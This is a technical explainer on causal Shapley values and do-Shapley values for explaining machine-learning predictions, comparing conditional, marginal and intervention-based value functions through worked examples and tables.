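# Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values: how they work and where they fail

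## Shapley values, observed features and features that are set

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Machine-learning researchers now use it to explain a model's predictions, treating the model's features (a patient's age, an applicant's income) as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Each feature gets a number, its attribution, for its part in moving one particular prediction away from the average one. The usual method bases this attribution on what one expects on observing the feature's value. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed causal Shapley values in *Causal Shapley Values*, and Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) proposed do-Shapley values in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. Both variants instead base the attribution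 on what happens when someone sets the feature to that value.

### The formula

Take $n$ features, and let $N$ stand for all of them. A coalition $S$ is a set of features whose values count as known or fixed, and $x_S$ stands for those values. A value function $v$ assigns every coalition a number $v(S)$: the expected prediction, or the expected outcome, when only the features in $S$ have their values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

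$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. This is because the features before $i$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders in all. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ is added. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) writes the same weight as $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$, which shows that each coalition size has a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two other features alone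 has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3.

Two features leave only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(1)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2)-v(2)],$$

where $v(1)$ is short for $v(\{1\})$. Suppose a model predicts 100 bike rentals on an average day, 140 when it counts as known only that the day is a Saturday, 120 when it counts as known only that the sun is out, and 150 when both do. Saturday adds 40 if it comes in first and 30 if it comes in second, so its attribution is 35. Sunshine gets the average of 20 and 10, which is 15. Together they make up the 50 rentals by which this day's prediction exceeds the average.

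Four properties pick out the Shapley value, and no other rule has all of them:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two value functions, the attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.

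Shapley's own list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value*, has three entries because its version of efficiency also covers the null player. Within any single order, the jumps telescope to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so any weighting of the orders keeps efficiency, as Heskes and colleagues point out. Favouring some orders over others can break symmetry.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

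In a game, $v(S)$ is what the players in $S$ can earn without the rest. A model's function $f$ needs a value for every feature, so it can't be run on the features in $S$ alone. Defining $v(S)$ for a model therefore requires choosing what to use for the features outside $S$. Shapley's theorem doesn't settle that choice, because it holds for any $v$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, rate the value function as "often the most consequential modelling choice" in the Shapley family. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found so many incompatible choices in use that they called the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason for trusting any one of them.

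Most users pick one of two. The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

To estimate it from a table of data, keep the rows that agree with the case at hand on the features in $S$ and average the predictions over those rows. The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. Here one keeps every row, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the values $x_S$, leaves the other columns alone and averages again. Much software calls the resulting attributions "interventional", for a reason that has to wait for the definition of an intervention. If the features are independent of one another the two averages coincide, and with correlated features they generally do not.

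Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far apart they can get. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them always be equal. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it never reads the second feature. For the case (1, 1) the numbers are:

| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
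| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the conditional choice, half of the credit goes to $X_2$, a feature that the program ignores. This doesn't violate the null-player property, because the property applies to $v$, and knowing $X_2$ raises the conditional $v$ from 1/2 to 1 by revealing $X_1$. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point about all the axioms, which hold for the set function but which users read as guarantees about the model.

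The effect also appears in real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model, without body mass index as a feature, to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey. Conditional values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model uses. Whether this is a defect depends on the user. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor might want such features to get credit, to find out whether a model still relies on a sensitive attribute through its correlates after someone has removed the attribute itself.

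Marginal values avoid this problem, but they can depend on the model's output for feature combinations that never occur. In the table, the marginal $v(2)$ averages $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,1)$, although the combination (0, 1) never occurs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model whose features include age and possession of a driving licence. Overwriting one column without the other produces licensed drivers under sixteen. The training data contain no such people, so the model's output for them is extrapolation. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical nuisance and the conditional behaviour as an error of principle. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both as serious.

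Neither average depends on what causes what. Every entry in the table would be the same whether the first feature copies the second, the second copies the first, or both copy a third variable.

### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph, which must not contain loops.

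The number of storks in a place correlates with the human birth rate. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that this correlation may well be useful for predicting births but is no help to a politician who wants to increase them. Suppose that half of all districts are rural ($Z=1$) and half are urban ($Z=0$). Storks nest ($X=1$) in 80 percent of rural districts and 20 percent of urban ones. Births per thousand inhabitants are $Y = 10 + 4Z$ plus noise with mean zero. The graph is $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, with no arrow between storks and births.

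Someone who observes storks has learned something about the district. Four in five districts with storks are rural, so

$$E[Y \mid X=1] = 0.8 \cdot 14 + 0.2 \cdot 10 = 13.2.$$

An intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as $do(X=1)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant 1 and leaves all other equations as they were. In the graph it deletes the arrows into $X$. If an agency puts storks in every district, half of the districts with storks are rural, as before, and

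$$E[Y \mid do(X=1)] = 0.5 \cdot 14 + 0.5 \cdot 10 = 12,$$

which is the average over all districts. The gap of 1.2 births comes entirely from the common cause. In general, when $Z$ covers all the common causes of $X$ and $Y$, the two quantities are

$$E[Y \mid x] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x,z]\,P(z \mid x), \qquad E[Y \mid do(x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x,z]\,P(z).$$

They differ only in the last factor. Observing $x$ changes the probabilities of $z$, and setting $x$ does not.

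Marginal Shapley values are called "interventional" because the $do$ operator is applied to the inputs of the computer program. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers that go into the model's input slots. Overwriting one slot does not change the others, so the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and the average under $do$ is the marginal average. Because the intervention changes only the program's inputs, it does not show what would happen if a person's actual income or weight changed.

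### Chains, forks and colliders

You can tell which variables carry information about which others from three small patterns of arrows. Heskes and colleagues give everyday examples of two. In a chain, season affects temperature and temperature affects bike rentals. Season then predicts rentals, but if it affects them only through temperature, it doesn't help predict them among days with the same temperature. In a fork, season affects both temperature and hotel occupancy. Over the whole year, hotels tend to be fuller on warm days, but within a single season this association disappears. In both patterns, observing the middle variable blocks the path between the outer two.

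A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and it behaves the other way round: the path is blocked until someone observes the middle. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. Measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, 60 on average, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and what they eat that morning is independent of it. Before the test comes back, then, the breakfast is no guide at all to the diagnosis.

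Now suppose the reading is 125. After a light breakfast of $C=20$, we would expect a reading of about 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, and Bayes' rule puts the probability of diabetes near 95 percent. After an average breakfast of $C=60$, the expected readings rise to about 109 and 149, and the probability falls to about 3 percent. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate a bigger breakfast are therefore less likely to have diabetes, though breakfast neither prevents the disease nor results from it. This is because a bigger breakfast accounts for more of the high glucose, which leaves less reason to suspect diabetes. Observing a consequence of the collider, such as a note in the patient's file that records the reading, has a similar effect.

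Setting the glucose level does not change the probability of diabetes. If a doctor could fix the level at 125 by infusion, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing both the level and the breakfast would leave the probability of diabetes at 15 percent.

### The model's output and the real outcome

So far $Y$ has been something in the world, such as births or a disease, while $f(X)$ has been the output of a program. They are easy to confuse because a good model makes them numerically close, but under intervention they can differ even when the model is as good as it can be. The best prediction of births from storks alone is $f(1)=13.2$ and $f(0)=10.8$. Putting storks in a district changes the prediction to 13.2, whatever it was before, so $E[f(X) \mid do(X=1)] = 13.2$, but expected births stay at 12. The program reads $X$, so an arrow from $X$ to $f(X)$ exists by construction,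 whereas an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ exists only if storks affect births.

Jung and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from explaining a real-world outcome by what the analyst has access to. Anyone who has a model can evaluate it on any inputs they like. A video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts and software bugs contributed to keeping its customers has only records of what happened, with no function it can evaluate. The two tasks are the same only if the outcome is itself the output of a known function, $Y=f(X)$.

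Whether marginal or conditional values are more useful depends on the task. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default on records from a peer-to-peer lending site, then simulated each applicant moving features to their average values in order of attribution. Following the marginal values lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional ones, as one would expect when the goal is to change the model's prediction. In a second experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional values, computed for a sparse linear model, ranked more of the 40 near the top. They spread credit over correlated genes, including ones that the model had dropped. This helps a biologist choose what to test next, but the ranking is based on association and cannot by itself distinguish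 genes that affect the response from genes that are only correlated with it.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf and colleagues call a prediction task causal if the features cause the outcome, and anti-causal if the outcome causes the features. *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) gives rain and a wet street as an example. Predicting from rain that the street will be wet is causal, while inferring from a wet street that it has rained is anti-causal.

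Schölkopf and colleagues call anti-causal prediction ubiquitous in machine learning. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where a person intends to write a 7 and that intention guides the hand that produces the image. The model then has to recover the 7 from the image. Diagnosis from symptoms has the same form. Many tasks are only partly anti-causal. In the blood test above, diabetes raises the glucose level but does not influence the breakfast.

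A model can accurately predict an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects, and you can't tell which it is doing from its accuracy. The difference appears when someone changes the features. If a model forecasts a wet street from the conditions that cause it, changing those conditions can change whether the street gets wet. For example, covering the street during a shower keeps it dry. But hosing the street down on a clear day only changes the output of a model that infers rain from wetness, and does not make it rain.

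## What setting the features removes from the attribution

Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values make the same change to the conditional value function. Write $T$ for whatever needs explaining, either the model's output $f(X)$ or the real outcome $Y$. Where conditional values use $E[T \mid X_S = x_S]$, both proposals use

$$v(S) = E[T \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Setting the features does not change the Shapley formula, its weights or its four properties. It changes which associations between the features in $S$ and $T$ can affect $v$, and the causal graph is enough to identify them.

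### Which paths remain

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Martin and Haufe explain that two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked, and that a single collider blocks a path unless it or one of its effects has been observed.

Setting all the features in the coalition $S$ deletes every arrow into them, so any remaining path from a feature $i$ in $S$ to $T$ starts with an arrow pointing away from $i$. If every arrow on the path points towards $T$, $i$ is a cause of $T$ along that path. Otherwise, two arrows meet head to head where the direction first reverses, which makes a collider. This collider is unobserved, and neither it nor any of its effects can be in $S$, because no arrows point into the features in $S$. The path is therefore blocked, and only directed paths from $S$ to $T$ remain open.

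A directed path may run through other features, called mediators. If education raises an employee's seniority and seniority raises the salary, then setting education changes the expected seniority and, through it, the expected salary. Once seniority is also in the coalition, setting it removes the arrow from education to seniority, so education can affect salary only by other routes. The Shapley formula averages over all orders in which features can enter the coalition, and a cause gets credit for an effect that runs through a mediator only in the orders where it enters before the mediator.

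Association through a common cause disappears, as it did when an agency put storks in every district. Janzing and colleagues work through a case with three features that share a hidden cause $Z$ and all affect $Y$. Setting the first feature gives

$$E[Y \mid do(x_1)] = \sum_{x_2,x_3} E[Y \mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,P(x_2,x_3),$$

while observing it would put $P(x_2,x_3 \mid x_1)$ in the last place. The analyst doesn't need to measure $Z$, because the other two features block the path through it. The formula also keeps the joint distribution of $X_2$ and $X_3$. Setting the first feature breaks its own tie to the other two and leaves their tie to each other alone.

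Setting a feature also removes association that runs from an effect back to its cause. Observing that an employee is senior raises the probability that they have a degree, but promoting them does not give them one. If $Y$ causes the feature, as diabetes causes a high glucose reading, setting the feature does not change $Y$.

The last kind of association arises from observing a feature. In the breakfast example, the size of the breakfast became a clue to diabetes only once the glucose reading was known. Martin and Haufe compare how observing or setting a second feature affects a path between a feature and the target. If the second feature is the middle of a chain or a fork on that path, either action blocks the path. If it is a collider on the path, or an effect of one, observing it may open the path, but setting it never does.

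What these rules remove depends on whether $T$ is $Y$ or $f(X)$. Every feature the model uses has an arrow straight to $f(X)$, so a directed path to $f(X)$ always remains, even if the feature has no effect on $Y$. The intervention also doesn't change $f$. If a model has learned from observed patients to give less weight to a high reading after a big breakfast, that adjustment is part of $f$ and remains when someone sets the features.

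### Two features that always agree

Jung and colleagues give a small example in which the attribution depends on whether the common-cause path is included. Two binary features, $V_1$ and $V_2$, share a hidden cause and are always equal. Both are 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half. Only $V_2$ affects the outcome $Y$. To get numbers, let $Y = V_2$ and take a case in which both features are 1.

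Conditional values give each feature 1/4 because observing either one reveals the other. They gave the same result for the model that used only one of two identical features.

Setting $V_1$ to 1 removes the hidden cause's effect on $V_1$. $V_2$ still follows that cause and equals 1 with probability 1/2, so $v(1)$ stays at the average outcome, 1/2. Setting $V_2$ to 1 makes $Y$ equal to 1, regardless of $V_1$.

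| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| With do | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first feature now adds nothing in either order, and the second adds 1/2 in both. When both features are 0, the attributions have the same sizes but the opposite sign. Jung and colleagues use the example to show that conditional values can be nonzero for a feature that has no causal effect on the outcome. One of their axioms for do-Shapley values forbids this.

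The attributions of 0 and 1/2 come from the graph. Data from this example would contain only two kinds of row, one with $V_1$, $V_2$ and $Y$ all 0 and one with all three 1. If $V_1$ caused the outcome instead, the rows would be the same but the attributions would swap. If $V_1$ caused $V_2$, with no hidden variable, setting $V_1$ to 1 would make $V_2$ and then $Y$ equal to 1. That would bring $v(1)$ back up to 1 and the attributions back to 1/4 each. So the do-based values are only as reliable as the causal assumptions behind them, and in a case like this no amount of data can check those assumptions.

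Computing $v(1)=1/2$ in this example requires averaging over cases with $V_1=1$ and $V_2=0$, which never occur. For a trained model, this means evaluating it on inputs where it has seen no data. Critics make the same complaint about marginal values, and setting features instead of observing them does not fix the problem when the features share a cause.

### Education, age and seniority

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use a salary example that has several kinds of path at once. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. All four variables are binary. Write $A=1$ for an older employee, $D=1$ for a higher level of education, $R=1$ for a senior rank and $Y=1$ for a high salary. The probabilities of a 1 are

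$$P(A)=0.25,\quad P(D)=0.25+0.5A,\quad P(R)=0.1+0.25A+0.5D,\quad P(Y)=0.1+0.5D+0.3R.$$

Observing that an employee has higher education raises the probability that they are older from 0.25 to 0.5. Setting their education to that level leaves the probability at 0.25 because, as Parafita and colleagues remark, granting someone a degree can't change their age.

For the coalition that contains only education, the equations give a value of 0.705 with the marginal function, 0.799 with $do$ and 0.818 with the conditional function. The values differ because the functions include different paths between education and salary. The marginal function leaves seniority at its usual distribution, so it includes only the direct effect of education on salary. Using $do$ adds 0.094 because education also makes employees more senior. The conditional function adds another 0.019 because better-educated employees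 tend to be older and older employees tend to be more senior, which is an association through age rather than an effect of education.

For an employee with a 1 on all three features, the probability of a high salary is 0.9, against an average of 0.3925. The three methods divide the difference of 0.5075 as follows:

| Value function | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.313 | 0.195 |
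| Conditional | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| With do | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.111 |

Explaining the salary and explaining a perfect model of it give the same values here, because the features cause the salary and no hidden variable confounds them. The last two rows differ most on seniority. Observing a senior rank raises the probability of higher education from 0.375 to about 0.78, so conditional values give seniority some of the credit that belongs to education. Setting the rank with $do$ leaves that probability at 0.375, so seniority no longer gets this credit.

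Age affects salary only through education and seniority, so the marginal function attributes nothing to it, whereas $do$ attributes more than a quarter of the total to it. People disagree about which number is right because they disagree about what exactly someone sets.

### Setting the person or setting the input

Janzing and colleagues also apply the $do$ operator, but to the program's input slots, which gives marginal values. In their graph, each real attribute has an arrow to its own slot, and each slot has an arrow to the output. The attributes may cause one another in any way, but no slot has an arrow to another.

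A slot can therefore affect the output only directly, with no mediators. With $X$ standing for the slots, this gives

$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The result holds whatever the causal relations among the attributes are, including when the thing that the program predicts is a cause of its features. The only causal knowledge it requires is that a program's inputs cause its output, which nobody disputes.

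Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the right quantity to use for attribution. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP software in 2017, had defined their attributions with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, the software approximated them with marginal ones, under the assumption that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, and Janzing and colleagues consider this a step backwards.

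Their experiments support this, though less than they might seem to. They used linear models, $f(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, and took $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ as the true attribution of feature $j$. Marginal values came closer to this standard than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones carried during everyday activities. But for a linear model, this standard is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so it leaves out what a feature does by changing another feature. The experiments show how far conditional values can differ from the direct effect, but not that an explanation should report the direct effect.

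Heskes and colleagues accept the value function with $do$ but reject that last step, separating the real features from the model's inputs. Setting a real feature also changes the other real features it affects, and the model receives the changed values. Marginal Shapley values leave out these effects, so a root cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit however strong its influence. Heskes and colleagues object that people do not attribute causes this way.

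A published example compares two 13-degree days, one in fall and one in winter, using a bike rental model whose inputs include temperature but not season. Suppose the model adds 20 rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 15 in fall and 5 in winter. Both predictions are then 60 rentals above average. Marginal values attribute all 60 to temperature on both days, although 13 degrees is cool for fall and warm for winter.

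On the fall day, if season is set first, the expected temperature rises to 15 degrees and the expected prediction rises by 100. Setting the actual temperature then lowers the prediction by 40. If temperature is set first, it adds 60 and season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives causal values of 50 for season and 10 for temperature. On the winter day, the same calculation gives −50 for season and 110 for temperature, so the temperature's contribution makes up for the time of year.

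Heskes and colleagues base their argument on norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. In a Shapley value, the distribution used to average over unknown features serves as the normal alternative. On this view, the marginal function uses a crude standard of what is normal, since it compares a winter day with the whole year even when the season is known.

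This is a good argument about what people want from an explanation, but it doesn't show that Janzing and colleagues are mistaken about the program, which does treat the two days alike. Marginal values are based on what the program would output if someone changed only its inputs, while causal values are based on what it would output if someone changed the features in the world and the program then received all the resulting changes.

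In the salary example, the first question is about typing a higher level of education into a form. The second is about an employee who earns a further degree, may rise in rank because of it, and then fills in the form again. A developer checking whether the program reads the age field should use marginal values, which correctly give age a value of 0. The causal value of 0.141 would mislead that developer, much as the conditional value of 0.115 would. Someone who wants to understand why older employees get higher predictions learns nothing from the 0, because age affects the predictions through education and rank.

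Computing causal Shapley values requires knowing which features cause which, in addition to the model and table of data that marginal Shapley values require. A wrong arrow in the causal graph moves credit to the wrong feature.

### From the program to the real outcome

Neither question concerns the real outcome $Y$. When we want to explain $Y$, there may be no program and no input slots, so an intervention can only act on the real features. Janzing and Blöbaum co-wrote the argument for marginal values and later the do-Shapley proposal, which intervenes on real features. The two papers are consistent because the earlier one limits its claim to the technical system of inputs and output.

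Users still tend to treat conclusions about the model as conclusions about the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts more drownings when the ice cream sales figure in its input is raised, although selling ice cream doesn't cause drownings. The paper examines when such a change of input does reveal something causal. Its measure is simpler than a Shapley value. It is the average change in the prediction over the data when one binary input is switched from 0 to 1 and the others keep their observed values.

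They prove that a feature has a non-zero average change exactly when it is a direct cause of $Y$, under four conditions. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities of $Y$ precisely, the independences in the data must match those in the graph, there must be no unobserved variables, and the features must include no direct or indirect effects of $Y$. Once all the direct causes of $Y$ are known, variables further upstream add no information about it, so a perfect model does not need them. This fits the salary example, where the marginal function gives non-zero attributions to education and seniority, the two direct causes, and zero to age.

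In simulations that met the conditions, the features with non-zero changes matched the direct causes almost completely. The match got worse when Cheng and colleagues hid direct causes that had no cause or effect among the features. In graphs with 40 observed variables and a logistic regression model, the match averaged 83 percent with two hidden causes and 70 percent with six. So even under good conditions, changing a program's inputs can at most identify direct causes, not root causes. The condition about effects of $Y$ also rules out diagnosis from symptoms.

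### Two meanings of "interventional"

Both sides of this argument use Pearl's do-operator, and both can fairly call their approach "interventional". In the SHAP software and much of the literature around it, the word refers to setting the program's inputs, while in causal inference it refers to setting a real variable and letting the effects spread. Parafita and colleagues use the causal inference meaning when they describe do-Shapley values as relying on interventional queries.

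The proposals got their names partly because of this confusion. Heskes and colleagues chose "causal" because "interventional" already referred to explanations of the algorithm that ignore causal relations among the features. Jung and colleagues renamed the formula "do-Shapley" to make clear that it depends on the $do$ operator.

Usage is still inconsistent despite the new names. In a 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey call the marginal value function "interventional" and describe it as a hard intervention. They also define a causal feature effect through Pearl's calculus and warn against confusing attribution with causation. Even "causal" can have both meanings. Bucur (2025), who co-wrote the causal Shapley proposal, lists the marginal value function in a slide presentation as a first idea for incorporating causality into Shapley values.

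A user can usually tell from a program's required inputs whether its Shapley values account for the effects of features on one another. If the program requires only a model and a table of background data, its "interventional" values are marginal, and setting one feature never changes another. A program that accounts for these effects requires a causal graph, or at least an order in which the features can affect one another.

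## Causal Shapley values: explaining a model's output

Heskes and colleagues start with a trained model $f$, one case with feature values $x$, and the average prediction $E[f(X)]$. They want to divide the difference between $f(x)$ and that average among the features, taking into account how the features affect one another in the world. Imagine someone setting the features to their values one at a time, in some order. After each step, the features that are still free respond to the ones already set, and the expected prediction changes. If $S$ contains the features that come before $i$, the contribution of $i$ in that order is

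$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S),\qquad\text{with } v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

The causal Shapley value of $i$ is the mean of this contribution over all $n!$ orders.

Writing $z$ for possible values of the features outside $S$, the value function is

$$v(S)=\int f(x_S,z)\,P(X_{\bar S}=z\mid do(X_S=x_S))\,dz.$$

The causal assumptions enter only through the probability $P$, which is also the only place where marginal and conditional values differ from causal ones.

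### What the four properties guarantee

The four Shapley properties hold for any value function, so causal values have them too. When every feature is set, $v(N)=f(x)$, so by efficiency the attributions add up to $f(x)-E[f(X)]$. The attributions are also linear in the model, because the distribution of the free features does not depend on $f$. For example, if a bank averages two credit models, each feature's attribution in the averaged model is the average of its attributions in the two. Under the null-player property, a feature gets zero attribution if adding it to a coalition never changes the expected prediction, either directly or through other features.

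Symmetry is easier to misread. It gives equal attributions to features that add the same amount to $v$, but a model can treat two features alike even when they add different amounts. *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning* (Sijben, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the proposal's co-authors, gives an example in which $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $X_2$ copies it. The table shows the attributions $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ for the case (1, 1). The last two models are Sijben's, and the first row applies the same arithmetic to another model.

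| Model | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1$ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |
| $f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (3/8, 1/8) |
| $f=x_2$ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The model in the middle row gives both features the same weight, yet $X_1$ gets three times the credit of $X_2$ because $X_1$ affects the prediction directly and by changing $X_2$. All three models make identical predictions on every case that can occur, and their conditional values are identical. Their causal values differ because computing $v(2)$ means setting $X_2$ to 1 while $X_1$ remains 0 half of the time, and the models' predictions differ at (0, 1).

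### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can change a prediction because the model reads it or because it changes other features that the model reads. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by inserting an intermediate step. Let $L$ stand for the features that come later in the order than $i$, and define

$$m=E[f(x_S,x_i,X_L)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

Here the model receives the value $x_i$, but the later features keep the distribution they had before anyone set $i$. The contribution then splits into

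$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\underbrace{m-v(S)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{v(S\cup\{i\})-m}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

The direct effect comes from plugging in the feature's value, and the indirect effect comes from the shift in the other features. Averaging each effect over all orders splits the causal Shapley value into a direct part and an indirect part.

For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_k$, the direct effect of feature $i$ is $\beta_i\,(x_i-E[X_i\mid do(x_S)])$, the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its expected value after the features in $S$ are set. The indirect effect is the sum, over the later features, of each feature's coefficient times the change in its expected value when $X_i$ is set to $x_i$.

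In the salary example, the model is $0.1+0.5D+0.3R$, where $D$ is education and $R$ is seniority, and education has a causal attribution of 0.256. Its direct effect is $0.5\cdot(1-0.375)=0.3125$ if education comes before age. If age comes first, the expected level of education is already 0.75, so the direct effect falls to 0.125, and the mean of the two is 0.2188. Education has an indirect effect only in orders where it comes before seniority, and this effect averages 0.0375 over all six orders. Age has only an indirect effect because it isn't in the model's formula. Seniority has only a direct effect because it doesn't affect any other feature.

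The direct part of a causal value can differ from the marginal Shapley value, even though marginal values contain only direct effects. Education's marginal value was 0.313, well above the 0.219 for the direct part of its causal value. The marginal calculation always compares the employee's education with the average over all employees. In half of the orders, the causal calculation instead compares it with what is usual at the employee's age.

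The split also doesn't show which route an indirect effect takes. Age affects the predicted salary through education, through seniority, and through education's effect on seniority, and its 0.141 combines all three. A reviewer of Heskes and colleagues' paper noted that it isn't obvious how to divide an influence among many paths.

The same formula can split conditional values if features are observed instead of set. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) does this, arguing that although causal relations are more intuitive than statistical ones, people often don't know the causal relations among their features. However, the "indirect" part then includes associations that are not effects. In the salary example, seniority would get an indirect part, although it changes no other feature.

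### Four causal structures behind the same data

To show how much depends on the graph, Heskes and colleagues take two features with mean zero and $E[X_2\mid x_1]=\alpha x_1$, and a linear model that has learned to use only one of them, $f(x_1,x_2)=\beta x_2$. Four different structures could produce these data:

- **Chain**, $X_1\rightarrow X_2$. Season affects temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals from temperature.
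- **Fork**, $X_2\rightarrow X_1$. Here $X_2$ is the season and $X_1$ the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- **Hidden common cause**, $X_1\leftarrow Z\rightarrow X_2$. A genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, and the model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea.
- **Cycle**, $X_1\rightleftarrows X_2$. Obesity and apnoea each make the other worse.

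Most of the calculation is the same for all four. With no features set, the expected prediction is 0. Once $X_2$ is set, it is $\beta x_2$, whether or not $X_1$ is set as well. Only $v(1)=\beta\,E[X_2\mid do(x_1)]$ depends on the structure, and the two-feature formula reduces to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12 v(1),\qquad \phi_2=\beta x_2-\tfrac12 v(1).$$

In the fork and with a hidden common cause, setting $X_1$ does not affect $X_2$. So $v(1)=0$ and the attributions are $(0,\ \beta x_2)$. In the chain, setting the season shifts the expected temperature to $\alpha x_1$, so $v(1)=\alpha\beta x_1$. That gives

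$$\bigl(\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1,\ \beta x_2-\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1\bigr),$$

and Heskes and colleagues get the same answer for the cycle.

Asymmetric Shapley values use only orders that put causes before effects. In the chain, season therefore comes first and gets the whole indirect effect, so the attributions are $(\alpha\beta x_1,\ \beta x_2-\alpha\beta x_1)$.

With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=2$, $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, the prediction is 6 above average, and the three answers are (0, 6), (2, 4) and (4, 2). The next table uses the layout of the symbolic table in Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*.

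| Kind of Shapley value | Chain | Fork | Hidden common cause | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Causal | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Asymmetric causal | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

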